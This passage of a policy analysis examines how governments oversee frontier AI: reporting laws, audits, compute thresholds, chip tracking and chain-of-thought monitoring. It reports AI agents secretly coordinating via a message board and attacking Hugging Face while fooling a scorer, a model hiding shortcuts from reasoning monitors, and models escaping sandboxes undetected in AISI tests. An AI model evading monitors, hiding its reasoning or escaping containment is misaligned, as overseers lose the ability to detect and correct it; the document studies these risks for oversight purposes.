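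The government hopes for such an agreement. It plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common standards, transparency and independent verification, and it says it may still introduce protections before the talks end. A proposal in Australia for compulsory evaluations would face the same objection, because Australia also depends largely on models from abroad.

Until then, Britain relies on its AI Security Institute and the goodwill of companies. Metreweli put the institute's budget at £80 million a year and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, at least 25,000 times as much. Most of that £2 trillion has nothing to do with safety or frontier models, so the ratio exaggerates the mismatch. The gap is still a reason for the institute to check companies' work selectively instead of repeating all of it.

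### What remains out of sight

The table compares what each arrangement gives to governments.

| Arrangement | Compulsory? | What governments get, and when | What can stay out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | The model, before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Models from companies that haven't signed |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Models with strong hacking skills, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Other dangers, and internal use before access begins |
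| California's SB 53 (New York and Illinois have similar laws) | Yes | Safety framework in advance, quarterly summaries on internal use, a risk report by release day, incident reports within 15 days | Raw test results, most near misses, harms too small to count as catastrophic |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, documents and model access on demand, reports of serious incidents | Tests before release, if the research exemption covers them, and models that never reach the market |
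| EU Code of Practice | Only for companies that sign | A report on the model's risks before release, a description of intended behaviour, incident reports by fixed deadlines | The same information from companies that don't sign |
| UK testing | No | Models that companies choose to share | Everything that companies choose not to share |

Several of the most useful indicators are missing from the third column. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act requires developers to report how much of their research AI does, what share of planted sabotage their checks catch, or which training runs and tests their monitors cover. Information about monitor coverage would have been especially useful in July, because OpenAI's monitors did not cover its hacking tests. A company might include such figures in a summary or a risk report, but it doesn't have to.

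The arrangements also give no single official a complete picture. Suppose a company trains a model in Texas, tests it with CAISI, uses it internally and sells it in Europe. The Commission would know the approximate size of the training run, CAISI would know how well the model hacks, and California would have a summary of the risks from internal use. None of them would necessarily know what the others had learned. The unpublished federal framework could make this worse if it restricts sharing with foreign governments.

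### Checking a reported score

Documents are useful only if they are true. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises California's law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. The state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and its attorney general's suspicions.

Suppose a company reports that its model broke into the copied hospital network in 40 of 100 attempts, below the company's threshold of 50. The report could mislead officials in several ways, which they would need different kinds of access to detect.

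If the company made up the number, officials could expose it by running the test themselves, but they would need access to the model and the same tools and instructions. They would also have to allow for chance. If a model's true success rate is 40%, two honest runs of 100 attempts will usually differ by no more than about 14 percentage points, so a reported result of 40% and a second result of 50% would not prove that the company made up its number. With 1,000 attempts in each run, the results will usually differ by no more than about 4 points.

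Access to the model is less helpful if the company ran the test several times and reported the most convenient result. A model with a true success rate of 50% would typically score about 44% in the lowest of five runs. To catch selective reporting, officials need the records of every run, including those the company considered failures. Requiring companies to register tests before running them would make missing results easier to spot, as it does in medical trials.

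The number might also be correct but describe a different version of the model. A company could solve this by filing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any of them changes. An inspector could compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. For each update, the company would need to file a new fingerprint and explain why it did or didn't repeat the test.

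The EU has legal powers to obtain most of this evidence, and CAISI can get some of it by agreement. California's law has no routine procedure for obtaining it. The EU's advantage depends on how often the Commission uses its powers, since a developer that expects an evaluation once in ten years has less reason to be careful than one that expects an evaluation every year.

### Who should do the checking

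Governments don't have enough specialists to check every developer, so several proposals rely on private auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California passed laws in September 2026 that create a state register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, compares these auditors to accounting firms, which investigate a company's records and verify that it follows the rules.

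Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue or debt, but AI auditors have no agreed standard for what counts as a sufficient hacking test, so they may be limited to checking whether a company followed its own framework. AI audits could also share a well-known weakness of financial audits, where the company usually chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who finds too many problems could lose the client.

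The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. For example, a company could use a narrow audit as evidence in court that it had been careful. A regulator could reduce these problems by assigning auditors, paying them from a fee on all developers, and writing the audit questions. Auditors should also have time and access to look for dangers those questions don't cover.

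Records don't always show why people made a decision. OpenAI's logs might show that staff let a test continue on 27 June, but only those staff could describe what they believed about the risk, whom they told, and whether they felt pressure to keep going. Investigators therefore need to interview employees, preferably without their managers present. The interviews should include junior engineers as well as executives, because at OpenAI the people who saw the message board in May were not the people who led the response in July.

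Whistleblowers can reveal something that no official thought to ask about. SB 53 protects employees who work on assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. Developers may not punish them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with the power to act. Large developers must also give them a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

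An engineer who found AI agents leaving one another messages would struggle to meet that test, because a message board doesn't clearly point to 50 deaths. The engineer could be right to worry and still not know whether the law protects them. Protecting anyone who reports in good faith that a safeguard has failed would bring earlier warnings. Officials would also get more mistaken reports, but that is a modest drawback if the reports stay confidential.

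Some legislators want outsiders to be present in AI companies all the time. California's proposed Assure Act would place independent safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). This resembles the embedded evaluators that Amodei supports, except that a company couldn't end the arrangement when it became inconvenient. US nuclear power stations already have resident inspectors from the federal regulator.

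A resident inspector could see an alert on the day it appears instead of reading a summary three months later. In OpenAI's case, this would have helped only if the inspector had the right to see security alerts and the confidence to question the staff's judgement that the test could continue. Inspectors who spend years in one company may also come to share its assumptions. Regulators can rotate them, but each new inspector needs time to learn how the company works. Despite these problems, resident inspectors seem the best available way to catch harm that occurs before release, because every other method depends on the company noticing something first or on officials knowing when to visit.

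Investigating an incident requires different powers from routine auditing. California's reporting form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, which is enough to open an investigation but not to conduct one. Investigators must be able to order a company to preserve evidence, since OpenAI's repairs erased the agents' first message board before anyone understood its importance. They also need to decide for themselves what to investigate and what to publish, which METR could only partly do because it was working at OpenAI's invitation. Aviation authorities have these powers when they investigate crashes, and companies don't expect to negotiate the scope of those investigations.

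### What California still has to decide

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long study of these problems. It explains SB 53 as a response to uncertainty about what to regulate. Companies know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The study's writers have first-hand knowledge of the subject, but some now work for organisations with a stake in it, one at the California office that receives the reports and another at Anthropic.

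So far, the law has done more to establish trust than verification. Singer and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They also identify several decisions that will affect what the law achieves.

One question is which companies the law should cover. The limits on compute and revenue are easy to apply, but the compute limit will miss more models of a given capability as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would need only 10^26 in two years and fall outside the law. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future. The state could lower the compute threshold, but the law would then cover many harmless models.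 Alternatively, it could add a capability test for models just below the threshold.

Another is how much detail a safety framework must contain. Because a large developer has to comply with whatever it publishes, a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. A promise to hold back any model with more than 50 break-ins is much easier to break than a promise to "take appropriate measures." A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore test a model, count 60 break-ins, raise its threshold from 50 to 70 and release the model before the public learned of the change. The state could close this gap by requiring notice before a weaker threshold takes effect.

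Officials must also decide how to sort incident reports, which can come from the public as well as from developers. Suppose the Office of Emergency Services receives 2,000 reports in a year and 10 describe something serious. If its first screening flags 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the rest, staff will have about 109 to read closely and will miss one serious case. That workload is manageable only if the screeners know what a dangerous incident looks like. OpenAI's own responders misjudged the warning in June, and a state official with only four lines of description would find the same judgement harder.

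Singer and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The three-month reporting schedule works only if not too much changes between summaries. If research went ten times as fast, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. California could tie the schedule to events instead, for example by requiring a new summary whenever a company gives a more capable model access to its research systems.

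A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The bill, which nobody has formally introduced, would also set up a federal framework. If Congress passed it in its present form, it could conflict with some of the testing requirements California's legislators have just proposed, and the federal government would then need its own way of finding out what companies do with models before they release them.

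## Why might AI risks become harder to see?

Most current ways of monitoring AI depend on facts about the technology that may change. California and the EU use training compute to identify the models that deserve attention, which works only while dangerous models take a lot of compute to train. OpenAI's monitors check chains of thought, so they help only if models' plans appear there. If either fact changes, companies could keep filing the same reports and running the same monitors but learn less from them.

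*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists changes that could leave governments unable to rein in AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo. Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote *Declare and Justify*, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers have drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Barnett wants governments to remain able to stop or slow frontier development if they decide it is too dangerous. This aim differs from seeing risks early, but the two overlap because a government has to find a training run before it can stop it.

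### Barnett's four groups of pathways

Barnett imagines governments banning training runs above a compute threshold. To enforce the ban, they would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that weakens the threshold, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models. Governments would have to act before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

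Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose this ability, in four groups:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers learn to fool the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Compute thresholds | | Training spreads across many small clusters; limits on research fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less training compute |
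| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between major powers change | |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and some are easier to defend than others. The claim that a released model can't be recalled is hard to dispute, since the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Barnett argues that even an unreleased model would be a lasting problem. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a company that deleted its model could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained. Barnett's rating of company influence as reversible is harder to defend, because Barnett predicts that AI companies will grow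 richer and lobby harder but doesn't explain how governments would reverse that influence.

The political pathways mostly affect whether governments would act on what they know. The other pathways also affect what governments can know, and Barnett finds no reliable way to tell whether a point of no return is near on those pathways. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to tell before training what a model will be able to do, or how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself.

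The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is more hopeful. It recommends the "indications and warning" method that intelligence agencies use, in which analysts agree in advance on the signs that would precede an event, then watch for them. Barnett could still be right, because signs can show whether a risk is growing without showing how close it is. A government might learn that the number of untracked chips had doubled in a year and still not know whether that was enough for a dangerous training run. But it is useful to know whether the risk is growing. The claim that no warning will come is also almost impossible to test, though the separate mechanisms are easier to check.

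### Why compute thresholds wear out

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If the amount falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C operations today will take this many after t years:

C / r^t

Barnett cites estimates of r that range from 3 to 60. The table applies them, and an intermediate value of 10, to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would need about 58 days to train this model.

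| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed for a 58-day run after two years | Time until the model needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 5,600 | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 500 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 14 | 7 months |

At the lowest rate, training the model after two years would still take just enough compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the highest rate, a developer could train it on 14 chips, and no government could realistically find every group of 14 chips.

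The estimates differ so widely partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 study, led by Epoch, of how much compute language models needed to predict text equally well. The 60-fold figure comes from a 2025 post by Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher, who wrote in its title that "catch-up" progress "might actually be" that fast. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability.

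Developers who are catching up can copy methods that worked, avoid those that failed, and train on the answers of stronger models. Results also depend on the measure used. Further training can greatly improve a model's score on a coding test without making it much better at predicting text, so a study of text prediction would miss that gain. But developers can also tune a small model to do well on popular tests, which makes it look closer to a large one than it is. The 60-fold fall could therefore be smaller in real use.

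The faster rate is more relevant to a government that wants to know how soon a small group could reproduce a known danger. The slower rate may be a better guide to how soon a new danger could first appear in a model below the threshold. Leading companies use efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to cut spending, so the first model with a new dangerous skill will probably still come from a very large training run. A fixed threshold would then still cover the leading companies' newest models for years, but a growing number of models from other developers would fall below it.

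Compute thresholds also become less effective, even if the total compute required doesn't fall, as developers learn to train one model across many small clusters, none of which looks large enough to matter. Barnett cites a 2026 paper by a group that trained a model with 72 billion weights on computers connected over the internet, though that is still well short of a frontier model. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the unusual data traffic from such training, although a skilled developer might disguise it.

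Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute. But if a model needs a great deal of reasoning to become dangerous, only large clusters could provide the computing power, and governments may already be watching those.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

The most direct evidence that risks are becoming harder to see comes from chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, describes readable reasoning as a useful but possibly fragile way to catch a model that intends to misbehave. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

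Monitors can learn from a model's written reasoning because some tasks are too hard for the model unless it writes out the steps, and because models tend to think in writing even when they don't need to. A company can weaken this tendency through training, and models need to write less as they become able to do harder tasks without it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes an example of damage from training. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. By the end of training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

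Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start and 1,260 in the same set at the end. The number it took without mentioning them would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. The total would have grown by about a quarter, but staff who relied on the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk slightly, and staff who counted suspicious words would think it had shrunk by more than half.

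In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very probably caused the change. This was one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized model. Companies can avoid this kind of damage, but they have to notice the mistake, and here the figures that looked best were misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

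The effect of better models is much harder to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models could do more without written reasoning if they predicted text better after pre-training or had certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

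A company can't easily prevent this, because predicting text well is the whole purpose of pre-training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the same link and asks every leading company to publish such evidence for its own models. The post also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes each word. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers said in September that Astra reasoned less in visible text. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and others had asked developers to report such changes.

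### How long will written reasoning stay informative?

Nobody has given a convincing date for when AI risks might become harder to see, but assessments became more pessimistic within a year. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning could reveal far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and answers alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models still struggled to control their chains of thought.

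That last result was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide a plan in it. But it didn't hold equally for every company's models. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning very well, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that revealed it didn't exist yet.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the change in its pre-release tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model AISI tested solved problems that would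 take about six minutes.

These times are estimates of difficulty, and a single jump from 6 to 40 minutes is a poor basis for predicting the next one, particularly if a change of design caused it. Solving a mathematics problem also differs from planning to deceive someone. Still, if a piece of sabotage takes as much thought as a 20-minute problem, earlier models would have had to write down some of their reasoning, and Astra might not have to.

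AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. As models improve, their reasoning on long tasks may therefore stay readable for longer than their reasoning on short ones. That would help monitoring, because an agent usually needs many steps to do serious damage. AISI gives no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

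If a model's reasoning becomes less useful, monitors can still watch its actions. AISI tested this by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, an unidentified one code-named DERWENT, did so in 32%.

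AISI's 45% figure comes from testing a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions, so stronger sandboxes seem to make escape harder and monitoring easier. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

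However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, even when it isn't trained for that purpose. OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning could also be true, because a model may write more openly by default while becoming better at hiding things when it has a reason to. Written reasoning is likely to remain useful for monitoring long tasks by models that aren't trying to hide anything, but it is already weaker evidence that a capable model has no hidden plan.

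### Chips in more places

Governments can find large training runs because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett expects chips to spread through ordinary sales and smuggling. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which a technology company's co-founder faced charges of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. If each chip cost $50,000, including surrounding equipment, that would be 50,000 chips, as many as the cluster in the earlier example had.

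The number of hidden AI chips could grow even if governments can still find most chips. Suppose governments can locate 99% of chips, and the total rises from 10 million to 30 million. The number of hidden chips would rise from 100,000 to 300,000, enough for six clusters of 50,000 chips instead of two. Officials should track the number of missing chips as well as the share they can account for.

The prospect of controls could encourage states to hide their chips. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that armed forces may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Even a government that had declared every chip would then struggle to convince its rivals that it had.

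Chip production is much easier to watch. A few factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print the circuits. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so Barnett doesn't expect this to change soon. A government with the factories' sales records would know how many new chips existed and who first bought them. It would lose track of them only when they were resold, and new chips could be designed to report their location. This is a strong reason to doubt that hardware will soon become impossible to track, although these measures would do little to locate chips that smugglers have already moved.

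### Models that stay inside companies

If companies keep more of their best models for internal use, outsiders will have less chance to find faults in them. Most of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so no customer could have noticed its tendencies before the attack. A company may have good reasons to withhold a model that would be dangerous in the hands of criminals, but withholding it also prevents the public from seeing how it behaves.

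A constant delay before release also hides more as progress speeds up. Suppose companies use each model for six months before releasing it, and the time horizon of their best models doubles every four months. By the time the public can test a model, the company's best model will have a time horizon nearly three times as long. If AI-run research shortens the doubling time to two months, it will be eight times as long.

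The research itself may also become harder to follow. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, a Help Net Security article on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, describes agents that write, edit and run a growing share of companies' code with light human oversight between steps. Some of that code may become part of the systems that train and test the next model. Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' estimates of the level of automation, based on indirect signs, to be far less reliable than the companies' own records.

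It is less clear that internal models have become harder for governments and evaluators to see. In 2026, METR studied the internal models of four companies, Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and California began requiring summaries of the risks from internal use. None of these arrangements existed in 2024. The danger is that internal work will grow faster than this access, which depends largely on the companies' consent.

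### Depending on AI to watch AI

Barnett worries that societies will come to depend on AI so heavily that restraint becomes unpopular. If AI were restricted, businesses would lose money, armed forces would lose tools, and some people would lose a companion. This would make governments less willing to act on risks, and perhaps less willing to look for them, but it wouldn't hide evidence. Job losses and misuse could also turn the public against AI, so restraint could become more popular instead.

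Two other kinds of dependence do make risks harder to see. One affects organisations that use AI agents in place of staff. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulators normally hold a business responsible because its people know the risks and control the work. With an AI agent, that knowledge is divided. The developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about the failures. A software company that adapts the model for the bank may also create a new risk without realising it.

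For example, the developer might know that its model sometimes repeats an action when a connection fails, and the bank might know that its agent sends payments. Neither fact is alarming alone, and commercial secrecy may prevent anyone from connecting them until customers have paid twice. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing such risks, and want regulators to become more active and oversee the whole supply chain. Their conclusion is too strong for small, repairable errors like a duplicate payment, which a bank can refund and learn from, but more convincing for an agent that can do lasting damage before anyone reviews its work.

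The other kind of dependence affects the investigators. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR used AI assistants to process the evidence from the Hugging Face attack, which included the transcripts and about 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. METR repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text the assistants could process, from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. At the final limit, they could process about as much text as a million people reading at once.

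Nobody could check more than a tiny sample of that by hand. Investigators can reduce the risk by using models from several developers, planting known facts to see whether the assistants find them, and reading the most important passages themselves. These checks work best against careless errors. They would work less well if the assistants shared the tendencies of the agents under investigation and had a reason to cover for them.

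### What is becoming easier to see

AISI interviewed 25 experts about the future of oversight in May 2026 and found that existing techniques largely worked well on the AI systems of the time. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* names four places where overseers can look for problems: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), identifies more than 20 ways this oversight could deteriorate. The experts disagreed about some of the most important ones, including whether developers will adopt designs that reason entirely in hidden internal states.

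Researchers are getting better at reading activations, which could make up for some of what monitors lose when models write less. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small statistical model that learns which patterns of internal activity go with something of interest, such as a request for help with hacking. Companies have begun to use probes in some products. Probes can reveal things a model doesn't write, such as the awareness of tests that Heidari and colleagues detected.

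A probe still has to learn from examples, so someone must know what to look for. More advanced tools might find thoughts that nobody had listed, but Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues don't consider them mature enough for general use in safety-critical decisions. They also note that training models to be more honest about their own behaviour is at an early stage. Interpretability is therefore the most promising replacement for written reasoning, but it isn't ready.

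Tests are improving too. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to measure how easily monitors can follow a model's reasoning, so other developers and outside researchers can now track the same property. This matters because some loss of oversight could go unnoticed if nobody routinely measured it, as AISI warned in May. By December, AISI was measuring several of the relevant properties before release.

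But test makers have to keep improving their tests to keep up with AI. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their limit within two years, and warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI develops quickly. They recommend tests with new questions every month, and secret question sets that developers can't train on. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which could cancel some of the benefit of better questions.

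The clearest improvement is in evidence from real incidents. In 2021, a government that wanted to know how AI agents behave when out of control would have had to rely on theory. METR now has transcripts from one such event, including the agents' private reasoning, and AISI has investigated an incident during its own testing. Developers can use these records to write threat models, train monitors and check whether their tests would have predicted what happened.

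Investigators will learn less from the next incident if agents no longer explain their reasoning in language people can read. METR could work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face because the agents reasoned openly and wrote to one another in plain language. Future systems might store their memories, and perhaps exchange messages, in formats that people can't read. The same attack would still leave server logs and stolen files, but it would be much harder to tell from these that the agents were trying to fool the scorer.

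## Should governments act before they know what to look for?

If some evidence about AI is gradually disappearing, governments have a reason to start collecting it soon. But they don't yet know which evidence will matter most, and rules written without that knowledge can waste money or give false reassurance. Governments have had the same problem with earlier technologies.

### Collingridge's dilemma

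In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can prevent a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that they rarely meet both conditions at once. At first the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive.

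*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today anyone can measure the pollution, but so much else has developed around the car that changing it is hard.

Both halves of the dilemma apply to monitoring AI. Early on, officials may not know what to observe, just as nobody in 1908 knew to test the air beside a road. Later, they may know but be unable to act, as Barnett fears in *The Closing Window*. AI may also be a harder case than Collingridge described. He expected waiting to at least bring knowledge, because a technology's effects appear in use. Waiting reveals some of AI's faults, but meanwhile models may stop writing down the reasoning that would explain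 those faults.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem, and advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that this means keeping several options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and continually looking for mistakes. By this standard, asking AI developers to fill in a form is a better early step than building a large licensing agency, because a form is easier to change.

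Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of what might go wrong. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee air pollution, they couldn't have known how to monitor it or what that would cost. Croy answers that predictability is a matter of degree. In 1990, for example, the effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast than the effects of the car were in 1908.

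History supports Croy on this point. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) finds that governments have often controlled new technologies well when the harm came about in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant. They have also managed some risks that were hard to calculate. Nuclear power was manageable because it involves few sites, competent operators and wide agreement that an accident would be terrible. Governments have struggled most with newly discovered ways of causing harm, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by chemicals once thought harmless. Parson also expects trouble with technologies too loosely defined to regulate as one thing, including AI.

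Frontier AI has some of the features that made nuclear power manageable, since a few companies build the most capable models in large data centres, but it lacks the same agreement about the danger. Some of its possible harms are also more familiar than others. Criminals broke into hospital computers long before language models existed, so officials know a good deal about what to watch for. They know much less about how an AI agent might deceive the people who supervise it. Whether governments know enough to act therefore depends on which harm they are trying to prevent.

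### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a similar problem the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to gather and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious dangers. Collingridge was mainly concerned that technologies become harder to change, while the report puts more weight on the speed of AI and the damage that bad rules can do.

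The report makes no policy recommendations. Contributors who would resolve the dilemma in different ways include Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, and Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan.

The report also distinguishes two reasons why policymakers lack evidence. Some evidence doesn't exist yet because researchers can't reliably predict or explain how models behave, and some is held only by the companies. Waiting may help with the first problem if researchers keep working on it, but it does little about the second. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using a message board. A government might never have learned this if nobody had to report it.

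### Preparing before the danger arrives

Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that being unprepared for advanced AI would do far more harm than preparing too soon. They pointed out that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that there might be less time to respond to AI.

The researchers want governments to have "comprehensive insight" into AI development. Developers would register their frontier systems and datasets, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and regulators would monitor supercomputer use. Outside auditors would work on site and could examine and fine-tune a model from the start of its development. The researchers consider it inadequate for companies to report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release.

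They also want stricter duties to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and to relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could then support the same law. Governments would have to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Developers would have to show that their plans kept the risks acceptable.

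The attack on Hugging Face supports the case for early access, because it happened during a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also supports it, finding that reliable testing before release has become harder. The automatic milestones are a weaker part of the plan, because somebody has to choose them in advance. Like the federal hacking benchmark, they would miss any danger they weren't designed to measure, whereas an auditor with broad access might notice it.

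### Resilience without prediction

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can reliably identify AI's risks before release. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue for resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs to reduce the damage it does. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used a new AI model, an old one or none.

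"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could help settle the question. It gives the example of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, and later observations resolved the uncertainty. The paper recommends that governments fund research to reduce such uncertainty, and prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

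Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licences for building powerful models fail this test. Limiting who can build AI might help contain superintelligence if it is coming, but if AI is a more ordinary technology, the same limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

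They still support monitoring. They describe better transparency as helpful however AI develops, and they list early warning systems, reports of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers among useful policies. They also borrow the phrase "evidence-seeking policies" for rules that would help governments track AI's use, risks and failures. They agree with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues on these points.

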